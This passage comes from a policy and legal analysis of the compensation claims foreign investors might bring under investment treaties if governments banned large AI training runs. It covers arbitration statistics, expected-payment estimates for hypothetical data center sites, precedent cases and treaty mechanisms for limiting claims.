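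Averaging the two results, 30% and zero, would be meaningless because two cases are too few to generalize from. Germany paid Vattenfall mainly because of a constitutional ruling, and the Dutch arbitrations ended without a decision on the coal ban.

The 30% figure is also high for a settlement. According to UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025), investors who won received on average about 25% of what they had claimed. Vattenfall therefore got a slightly larger share of its claim by settling than the average investor gets by winning. Boué similarly wrote that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even from a favorable award. A government that no court has ordered to pay would have good reason to offer less than 30%.

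### How often investors win, and how much

By the end of 2025 investors had brought 1,463 known treaty cases, according to UNCTAD's *Investment policy trends* (2026). Of the cases that had ended:

- 38% went in favor of the state
- 29% brought the investor money
- 17% settled
- 13% ended without a decision for other reasons
- 3% found a breach but awarded no money

These figures include cases that never reached a decision, so they understate an investor's chances in a case that does. Investors won money in about 41% of the cases that tribunals decided. The latest ICSID figures are less favorable. The law firm HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026, tribunals declined jurisdiction in 18% of decided cases and upheld at least part of the claim in 37%. Investors who got past the jurisdiction stage therefore won at least part of their claim a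 little under half the time.

UNCTAD's latest figures for the sums involved cover 2015 to 2024 and leave out interest and one extreme claim.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $982 million | $162 million |
| Amount awarded | $234 million | $40 million |

A few very large cases raise the averages far above the medians. The $1.2 billion settlement projected for Site B would be five times the average award and thirty times the median. But it would not be unprecedented, since investors had asked for more than $1 billion in 143 cases by the end of 2024.

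The share of their claim that winning investors receive also varies widely. Over ICSID's history, 22% of successful investors received less than a tenth of their claim and 45% received between a tenth and a half, according to HSF Kramer. Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states* reports that about a fifth received more than three-quarters.

The average of 25% is a share of what investors claimed, which may be much more than they lost. If the fund claimed $6 billion by adding optimistic projected profits to its $4 billion loss, a 25% award would be $1.5 billion, or 38% of the real loss.

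### What could a host state expect to pay?

A simple formula gives the average cost to the state if the case goes to an award:

Expected payment = claim × chance of jurisdiction × chance of liability × share awarded

Liability here means the tribunal finds a breach and rejects the state's defenses. The claims in the table are the losses at Sites A and B. The ranges are judgments based on the treaties and general success rates, so they are only a guide to the scale of the payments. In every row where the fund has a treaty, the share awarded is 20–50%.

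| Site, host and owner | Loss | Chance of jurisdiction | Chance of liability | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, France, Abu Dhabi fund | $2 billion | 60–90% | 5–25% | $12–225 million |
| Site B, France, Abu Dhabi fund | $4 billion | 60–90% | 15–50% | $72–900 million |
| Site B, Canada, Abu Dhabi fund | $4 billion | 70–90% | 2–10% | $11–180 million |
| Site B, United States, through a real Singaporean business | $4 billion | 40–80% | 2–15% | $6–240 million |
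| Site B, United States, held directly by an Abu Dhabi fund | $4 billion | 0% | – | $0 |

France has the highest range for the chance of liability because its 1991 treaty with the UAE has no security exception and leaves tribunals to decide how far regulation can go. The top of that range is about the rate at which investors usually win once a tribunal has accepted jurisdiction, and a state defending a genuine, general ban should usually do better. The chance of liability is much lower for Canada, whose agreement protects good-faith safety measures, and for the United States, whose agreement lets it decide what its security requires.

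Taking the middle of each range gives an expected payment of about $340 million for Site B in France. Under the same assumptions, France has roughly a 76% chance of paying nothing and a 24% chance of paying about $1.4 billion, before interest and legal costs, so a finance ministry that set aside $340 million would almost certainly have set aside too much or too little.

The formula should not be applied to a settlement figure, because the two sides have already considered the risk that the tribunal will decline jurisdiction or reject the claim. Multiplying the $1.2 billion settlement for Site B by a 24% chance of winning would give about $290 million, but it would count those risks twice. The settlement ratio only makes sense if the investor has a plausible claim, which a fund with no treaty is unlikely to have.

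Adding up the expected payments for many sites can also be a poor guide to the actual total, because one law can produce dozens of similar cases, as Spain's subsidy cuts did, and tribunals may decide them the same way. By UNCTAD's count, investors had won 31 of the 43 Spanish cases that had ended by 2024, but only three of nine similar cases against Italy. If the first tribunals to consider a training ban found it unlawful, later claimants would use those rulings, and the host state might lose most of its cases.

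### Other claims over phase-outs

Three other disputes are at least as relevant to a training ban as the general statistics, but none has yet produced a final award that a state must pay.

#### Rockhopper v. Italy

Italy banned oil drilling near its coast in 2010, exempted pending applications in 2012 and withdrew that exemption at the end of 2015. The tribunal in Rockhopper's case found an expropriation because an environmental decree had already given the company a right to its concession. Climate Case Chart's *Rockhopper v. Italy* describes a claim of perhaps $200–300 million, so the award gave the company most of what it claimed.

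An ICSID committee annulled Rockhopper's whole award in June 2025 because one arbitrator, Charles Poncet, had not disclosed that Italy had prosecuted him in the 1990s. The committee did not decide whether the tribunal had been right about the drilling ban or the valuation, so the tribunal's reasoning may still influence other tribunals.

The company had bought insurance against annulment, which will pay it €31 million. It has now filed the claim again, restarting the arbitration nearly a decade after its first filing (IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026)). Meg Kinnear, formerly ICSID's secretary-general, heads the new tribunal (IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission, with Meg Kinnear*).

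#### ExxonMobil, Shell and the Groningen gas field

The Dutch government closed Europe's largest gas field, at Groningen, after decades of extraction had caused more than 1,600 earthquakes. ExxonMobil filed a treaty claim in 2024 through a Belgian subsidiary. The tribunal's order shows that ExxonMobil is disputing the bills the government sent for repairing and strengthening homes, although IISD's *Fossil Fuel Giants Challenge the Netherlands Over Groningen Gas Field Closure* presents the claim as one over the closure. The field's operator, which ExxonMobil owns jointly with Shell, had paid €3.96 billion of these bills under protest. The tribunal will decide whether the Netherlands is liable before it considers damages (Simson, 2026, *Liability Up First In ExxonMobil Suit Over Dutch Gas Phaseout*). Shell filed its own treaty claim in December 2025.

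A separate arbitration under a 2018 contract covers most of the dispute over the early closure itself. IISD's *Aftershock in Groningen* (2026), written by a researcher at the campaign group SOMO, reports that the companies asked for up to €3 billion, including €1.8 billion for lost revenue, and that the government offered about €300 million. According to the paper, a final ruling is unlikely before 2028.

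The government's offer was about 10% of the demand, compared with Vattenfall's 30%. The companies also had a contract with a timetable for the phase-out, although the government says the timetable was only an assumption. A data center owner without such a contract would have less to bargain with.

#### AET v. Germany

The pending case most similar to a Gulf or Japanese claim over a training ban is the one that Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), a Swiss utility, filed against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) in 2023. According to UNCTAD, AET owns 15.84% of a coal plant at Lünen that Germany has ordered to close by 2031. Like the fund at Site B, AET is a state-owned minority shareholder in a fairly new plant. The intra-EU objection should not apply because Switzerland is outside the EU. Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025) notes that the ECT's sunset clause still protects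 such investments.

Germany is already disputing the value of AET's investment by pointing to the company's own history before the 2020 coal law. In the headings of its May 2026 pleading, published in Transnational Dispute Management's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), Germany contends that AET did no legal research on German law before investing, that between 2011 and 2017 it either tried too little to sell its shares or considered them worthless, and that offers for the plant in 2018 were well below expectations. If the tribunal accepts these arguments, AET could win on liability and still receive very little.

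A host state would search a data center fund's files in the same way. If the fund had written down the value of Site B because its tenant was in trouble, or had failed to find a buyer the year before the ban, records of either could matter more than the forecast from the fund's expert.

### The stakes investors have today

#### The United States

The owners of the largest known Gulf and Japanese stakes in American data centers, such as MGX's in Aligned and SoftBank's in SB Energy, would probably receive no treaty payment. A tribunal would have no jurisdiction unless they had invested through a real business in a country that has an investment treaty with the United States.

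Singapore's Temasek, an investor in one of the groups that bought Aligned, might have a claim, but the size of its interest in Aligned is not public. If it held 5% of the $40 billion company, and Aligned had no debt, its stake would be worth $2 billion. A ban that reduced the company's value by a quarter would then cost Temasek $500 million. With the table's odds for a Singaporean claim against the United States, the expected payment would be about $1 million to $30 million. The true figure could easily be lower, because Aligned is a landlord and many of its tenants could presumably continue with other work.

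#### Allied countries

The largest identifiable exposure outside the United States is MGX's stake in Campus AI in France. The first site is due to have 240 MW by the end of 2027, enough for a data center costing about $9.8 billion at $41 billion per gigawatt. MGX's share of the venture is not public, but if it were a quarter and the site lost half its value, MGX would lose $1.2 billion. With the odds used for Site B in France, the expected payment would be $22–277 million.

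If the first campus reached its planned 1.4 gigawatts before a ban, the same calculation would give a loss of $7.2 billion and an expected payment of $130 million to $1.6 billion. Both estimates assume that the partners own the chips. If they own only the buildings and power infrastructure, the figures fall by about two-thirds.

Japanese owners of data centers in Britain, Canada and Australia can bring claims under the CPTPP, but its security exception would make their chances closer to those of a Singaporean investor in the United States. So for now, most allied governments would probably pay less in treaty awards over a ban than in legal fees and voluntary compensation. France could owe much more, and the amount grows as MGX's venture completes each stage.

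### Collecting an award

States usually comply with awards or settle. An ICSID study of awards up to the end of 2021, cited by Quinn Emanuel, found that they did so in roughly 90% of the damages cases where the outcome was known. The Czech Republic, for example, paid $355 million to the broadcaster CME although the sum strained its budget. Because the study leaves out cases with unknown outcomes, and settlements after an award may be for less than the full amount, investors as a group have probably collected less than 90% of the money they were awarded.

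Courts in every ICSID member state must enforce the financial terms of an ICSID award as they would a final judgment of their own, and may check only that the document is authentic. Awards made under other rules depend for enforcement on the New York Convention, which has more than 170 members and lets courts refuse on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with the country's public policy.

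Finding state property to seize is harder because, under state immunity, creditors can generally take property that a state uses for business but not property it uses for government, such as an embassy. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who won an award against Russia, spent more than a decade pursuing Russian property in several countries and recovered only part of what he was owed.

Spain shows that a wealthy democracy may also refuse to pay. Its unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, leaving at least $1.3 billion outstanding, according to Quinn Emanuel. Most of these awards went to investors from other EU countries, who have had to turn to courts in the United States, Britain and Australia.

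Investors from outside the EU have had trouble too. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports that a federal judge in Washington issued a judgment on an award that began as a claim by the Japanese company Eurus Energy. Blasket now holds the right to the money. An investor can sell an award in this way instead of pursuing the state itself, though a buyer will normally pay less than the full amount.

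MGX could face similar resistance if it won against France and EU authorities objected to the payment. Its owners might also hesitate to seize French state property abroad, since the UAE buys French weapons and hosts a French military base. Even with good legal means of enforcing its award, MGX might accept less than the full amount to protect that relationship.

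## How could governments limit the claims before a ban takes effect?

Governments could limit claims most reliably by agreeing with investors' home states, before a training ban takes effect, that their investment treaties do not cover the ban. A treaty that only bans training would probably not limit claims, because a state can obey it and still compensate investors. Without an agreement on coverage, a host state could pay investors to give up their claims or design the ban so that investors lose less.

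| Tool | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban treaty with a clause barring claims | Host state and home state | Does not bind states that stay out |
| UN Security Council decision | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Any permanent member can block it |
| Excluding training bans from an investment treaty | The treaty's members | Hard to define, slow to ratify |
| Joint interpretation | The treaty's members | A tribunal may see a disguised amendment |
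| Ending an investment treaty and its sunset clause | The treaty's members | Removes protection from every industry |
| Payment for a waiver | Host state and everyone with a claim | The state may overpay |
| Careful design of the ban | Host state | May delay an urgent measure |

### Would a ban treaty override an investment treaty?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules on conflicts between treaties. The United States and France never joined it, but tribunals treat most of its rules as customary law.

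- Article 59 ends an earlier treaty if all its members join a later one on the same subject and either intend the later one to replace it or cannot apply both at once.
- Article 30 applies if the earlier treaty survives. Between states that have joined both, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one. A state that joined only the earlier treaty keeps its rights under it.
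- Article 41 lets some members of a multilateral treaty, such as the CPTPP, change it among themselves. The treaty must not forbid the change, and the change must not harm other members or defeat the treaty's purpose.

A host state would find it hard to rely on these rules alone. A tribunal might decide that a ban treaty and an investment treaty cover different subjects, as the *Achmea* tribunal did in 2010 when Slovakia argued that joining the EU had ended its investment treaty with the Netherlands. The two treaties may not conflict, since the state could comply with both by stopping training and paying for certain losses. Similarly, the *Santa Elena* tribunal held that an international duty to protect the land would not change what Costa Rica owed.

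A ban treaty could still reduce the damages. In 1978 Egypt canceled a Hong Kong company's tourist resort near the pyramids at Giza, and the next year the site was listed under the World Heritage Convention. In 1992 an ICSID tribunal ordered Egypt to pay more than $27 million, but it excluded profits from after the listing because the resort would then have violated the convention. On this reasoning, Site B's owner might recover the money it had spent, but not the income it would have earned from training runs after a treaty outlawed them.

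To block claims altogether, governments would need to include a clause in the ban treaty barring investors from seeking compensation under other treaties for measures that carry out the ban. States often include a provision in a new treaty on what happens to their earlier one, according to *Successive Treaties*, a chapter in a textbook on treaty law. If a state later leaves the ban, the clause should still cover the measures it took before leaving.

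#### Can an investor still sue if its home state has joined the ban?

Suppose France closes Site B to comply with a ban treaty, and an Abu Dhabi fund owns 40% of the site.

| The UAE's position | Can the fund sue France under their 1991 treaty? |
|---|---|
| Outside the ban treaty | Yes |
| Inside, with no clause on claims | Yes, but its government's support for the ban would help France show that the ban was reasonable |
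| Inside, with a clause barring claims | Probably not |

Even with the clause, the fund might have another route to arbitration if it held its shares through a real business in a third country. That country's treaty with France would still apply unless the country had also joined the ban. The ban's members would therefore need to include the countries where investors set up holding companies, as well as those where the money comes from.

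The investors' home states may be slow to join an agreement to limit AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a cautious scenario in which NATO members and China sign but some other countries stay out. Investors from Japan and the Gulf states, which are in neither group, could keep their treaty claims in that scenario. But Gulf governments control many of the largest investors. If the UAE joined, other members could ask it to have its state funds waive their claims as part of the bargain.

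#### What a Security Council decision would add

A binding UN Security Council decision could apply to states that refused to join the ban. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. In 1992 the International Court of Justice provisionally found that a resolution requiring Libya to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing prevailed over the aviation treaty Libya was relying on.

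A Security Council resolution that only ordered states to stop training would leave investors' claims intact, as a ban treaty would, because a state could pay compensation without violating the resolution. In 1991 the Council addressed this problem for its sanctions on Iraq by ordering all states to ensure that no claim by Iraq, or by anyone in Iraq, could succeed over contracts the sanctions had disrupted. A resolution on AI could include a similar order covering investors' claims.

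Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members would have to vote for the resolution, and China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States would each have a veto. European courts might examine how governments carried out the resolution. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Security Council sanctions list, partly because he had been given no hearing. An owner could cite that decision to argue that a resolution does not remove its property rights under EU law.

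#### What the draft AI treaties contain

The published drafts contain little about foreign investors. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, but none of its fifteen articles mentions investors, investment treaties or compensation. Neither does MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

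Their commentary does suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property, with appropriate compensation, to gather chips at monitored sites. An appendix proposes that governments buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity at those sites. These payments would encourage owners to bring in their chips, but might not cover the income they lost when training stopped.

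Parts of the draft agreement could lead to new claims. If a state broke the agreement, the governing council could require it to give up AI hardware. A state that withdrew would have to hand over its larger chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If a foreign fund owned the hardware, either measure would look more like a seizure than a limit on training.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same limit. The summary of the treaty's fourteen articles mentions neither investors nor compensation, and only states can use its dispute procedure. The omissions may reflect the drafters' limited legal expertise. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), an earlier version of the MIRI text, the drafters described themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

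### Changing the investment treaties

#### Excluding one subject

Governments can remove one subject from investor arbitration without changing the rest of a treaty. The Trans-Pacific Partnership did this for tobacco after Philip Morris sued Australia and Uruguay, and the CPTPP kept the clause. It lets a member refuse to arbitrate over a tobacco control measure even after an investor has filed a claim. The treaty's underlying protections still apply, so the investor's home state can bring its own case.

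A similar clause for training bans would stop the Japanese owner of a British data center from suing over a ban, but would not affect a Japanese company that owned a British railway. Amending the CPTPP for everyone would require all its members to agree. Japan and the UK could instead try to use Article 41 to exclude training bans only between themselves.

Negotiators would need to define carefully what an AI clause covers. The tobacco clause, for example, covers manufactured products but not leaf that a farmer still holds. For AI, they would have to decide whether to cover the seizure of chips, a ban that spared domestic owners, or the claim of Plant C, which lost its customer because of the ban. A very broad clause could let a government use safety as a pretext for taking over foreign businesses. Investors' home states would probably be more willing to accept a clause that covered only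 general bans and still allowed claims over seizure and open discrimination.

#### Joint interpretations

Two governments can also agree on what their existing treaty means. Under the CPTPP and the US agreement with Korea, an interpretation by the treaty's joint body binds tribunals. Most older treaties have no such body, but tribunals still have to take an agreed interpretation into account.

France and the UAE, for example, could declare that a general, good-faith ban on training is not an indirect expropriation. Their treaty leaves the question open, so a tribunal could reasonably accept their answer. A tribunal would be much less likely to accept an interpretation that let France seize chips without paying for them, because that would contradict the treaty's text.

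Interpreting a treaty is usually faster than amending it because an interpretation often needs no vote in parliament. But a tribunal may distrust an interpretation that governments issue during a case. The NAFTA governments narrowed fair and equitable treatment in 2001 while *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* was pending. The tribunal wrote that it would have considered this an amendment rather than an interpretation if it had needed to decide, and it still found that Canada had breached the narrower standard. Governments planning a training ban would therefore do better to publish their interpretation before anyone files a claim.

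#### Ending a treaty and its sunset clause

If France alone ended its investment treaty with the UAE, the sunset clause would protect existing investments for twenty years. If both governments agreed, they could delete the sunset clause first and then end the treaty. The Vienna Convention allows this under Article 54, which lets the parties to a treaty end it at any time if they all consent. Finke quotes Article 54 in discussing how to end an AI agreement rather than an investment treaty.

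In 2020, twenty-three EU members signed an agreement ending most of the investment treaties among themselves, along with those treaties' sunset clauses. A 2026 agreement on the Energy Charter Treaty was meant to achieve a similar result through interpretation.

Ending a treaty because of one law would also remove protection from investments that the law doesn't affect. French companies would lose their protection in the UAE, and Emirati owners of French hotels would lose theirs in France. The UAE would have little reason to agree unless it strongly supported the ban or got something in return. Both countries would give up much less by keeping the treaty and excluding claims over training bans.

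#### Do investors have rights that states cannot withdraw?

Investors could argue that they acquired a right to arbitrate when they invested, and that a sunset clause exists to stop governments from taking it away. Governments would reply that they made the treaty and can change it. Tribunals disagree about whether these rights belong to investors or states. When Mexico taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup, two groups of American investors sued under NAFTA. In 2007 the *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal treated the treaty's main protections as owed between states, but in 2008 the *Corn Products* tribunal held that they belonged to the investors.

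The timing of the change may matter more than this theory.

| When the two states remove the right to arbitrate | Investor's position |
|---|---|
| Before it invests | Almost no objection |
| After it invests, but before a ban | Can say it relied on the sunset clause, but has not accepted the offer to arbitrate |
| After a ban, but before it files | Stronger, because it has already suffered the loss |
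| After it files | Strongest, because both sides have consented to arbitration |

Under the ICSID Convention, once an investor and a host state have both consented to arbitration, neither can withdraw its consent alone. The host state therefore could not withdraw just because the investor's home state approved. If governments started changing their treaties only after announcing a ban, they might also prompt investors to file immediately.

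### Paying owners to give up their claims

Germany used contracts, mainly with RWE and LEAG, to end power generation from lignite, a soft brown coal. LEAG, an eastern German company, had taken over Vattenfall's lignite business and belonged largely to the Czech group EPH. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) records that the government considered closing the plants without compensation but rejected this because it would interfere more with the owners' property rights. The Bundestag approved the contract in January 2021.

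In their contract with Germany, RWE and LEAG gave up legal challenges to the coal phase-out, reportedly including treaty arbitration. In return, Germany promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion, subject to approval under the EU's state-aid rules.

The figures in the table come from the European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), which opened the investigation. Germany used a 7.5% discount rate to calculate the present values.

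| Germany's original estimates (€ billion) | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation promised | 2.6 | 1.75 |
| Present value of the compensation | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| Present value of lost profits | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Lost profits without plants due to close after 2030 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Germany's main estimate was that both companies would receive less than they lost. But much of the loss came from plants that Germany assumed could otherwise run until as late as 2061, and the European Commission doubted that plants would have run for up to 70 years. If the plants due to close after 2030 are excluded, the compensation exceeds the lost profits. However, Germany also argued that early closure would add €1.9–2.3 billion to RWE's costs for restoring its mines.

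In 2022, RWE agreed to close three large units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money, while two older units ran longer during the energy crisis. The European Commission approved the revised deal in December 2023. DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* reports that the Commission found RWE's lost profits were "measurably higher" than the compensation.

Part of Germany's payment to LEAG became adjustable. According to World Energy, about €1.2 billion was for social costs and restoring mines. About €550 million more was for lost earnings, and Germany could later adjust that amount for market conditions, carbon prices and the final closing date. Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025) reports that the last state-aid obstacle was removed in November 2025.

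#### The case for paying

A contract can set compensation before a dispute begins. Germany and the lignite companies agreed on terms within months of the 2020 closure law, while the dispute over its nuclear phase-out took ten years. RWE had closed six units by the end of 2022, before it received any compensation. A government that feared a dangerous training run could similarly use a contract to get a data center's owner to stop the run first and be compensated later.

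Payment may also buy cooperation that a court could not easily order. Data center owners know which chips they have, who uses them and how the machines connect. An owner with a contract would have a reason to share that information and help inspectors. The two sides could also revise the terms if circumstances changed, as Germany and RWE did.

Paying for a waiver can take years to finalize and may not prevent every claim. LEAG's contract took almost five years to pass EU review, and a French payment to Campus AI might need similar approval. A waiver also has to bind everyone who could sue, including foreign shareholders, their holding companies and lenders. If only Site B's project company signed, the fund that owned 40% of it might still bring a claim.

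#### The case against paying

Owners usually know more than the government about what their business is worth. Critics of the lignite deal told the European Commission that many older plants were losing money and would have closed anyway. They also said that the law had no clear formula for calculating the payments, and that the prospect of being paid encouraged owners to keep unprofitable plants open. A data center owner whose main tenant was about to leave would have the same reason to wait for a ban.

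Germany held annual auctions from 2020 to 2026 in which owners of hard coal plants could bid for payments to close, with forced closure and no compensation from 2027. An auction makes owners compete to accept lower payments. It did not suit lignite because two companies controlled about 90% of the capacity, and it might not suit a country with only a few large training sites either.

Compensation can also encourage risky investment, because investors who expect the state to cover their losses may keep building training sites as a ban becomes more likely. A government could reduce this problem by excluding money spent after a published date and paying only for costs the owner had not yet recovered.

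The earlier estimate for Site B in France can be used to work out a rough price for a waiver. It put the fund's average result from arbitration at $340 million. If both sides accepted that estimate and each expected to spend $20 million on the case, any payment between $320 million and $360 million would leave both better off. But the other owners might demand the same terms. If the fund received $340 million, paying all the owners at the same rate would cost about $850 million in total, and $510 million of that would go to owners who might have no treaty claim.

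### Designing the ban to cause smaller losses

A host state can do much to limit claims on its own. The most valuable step is to keep inference legal, which in the main example reduces the fund's loss from $4 billion at Site B to $2 billion at Site A. Scher and colleagues would allow inference and let large data centers remain privately owned. Under their proposal, however, inspectors could order chips to stay off if they could not verify how the chips were used. The owner of a site like A could then suffer a loss like Site B's, so the government should give the owner time to install better monitoring wherever that is safe.

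Miotti would go further and prohibit using models above the limit as well as developing them. Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 calculations. An inference business could lose many of its best products under Miotti's version.

Owners would also lose less if they could sell their chips. The MIRI draft presumes approval for sales within and between member states, though each transfer would need 14 days' notice. A government could also set up a public buyer of last resort.

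Giving owners enough notice is more difficult. The Dutch coal owners had up to ten years, but Scher and colleagues would give states only 120 days to register larger chip clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Long notice could also lead developers to rush through their largest training runs before the ban. The government could partly avoid these problems by stopping large runs immediately and giving owners longer to convert their buildings, renegotiate leases and find new customers for their power.

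Exemptions from the ban need published criteria. The MIRI draft lets an international technical body approve activities such as safety tests and medical AI, but gives the United States and China a veto. If that body exempted an American-owned site and rejected a similar foreign-owned one without explanation, the foreign owner could accuse the United States of discrimination. Written reasons based on the criteria would make the decision easier to defend.

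The ban's end date also affects the owner's loss. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organization would determine when developers could safely resume. An owner might keep its grid connection and buildings through a three-year ban if it had a real prospect of reopening, but abandon them under an indefinite ban. It would have little reason to wait if governments neglected the safety research, as Ontario did with its wind studies.
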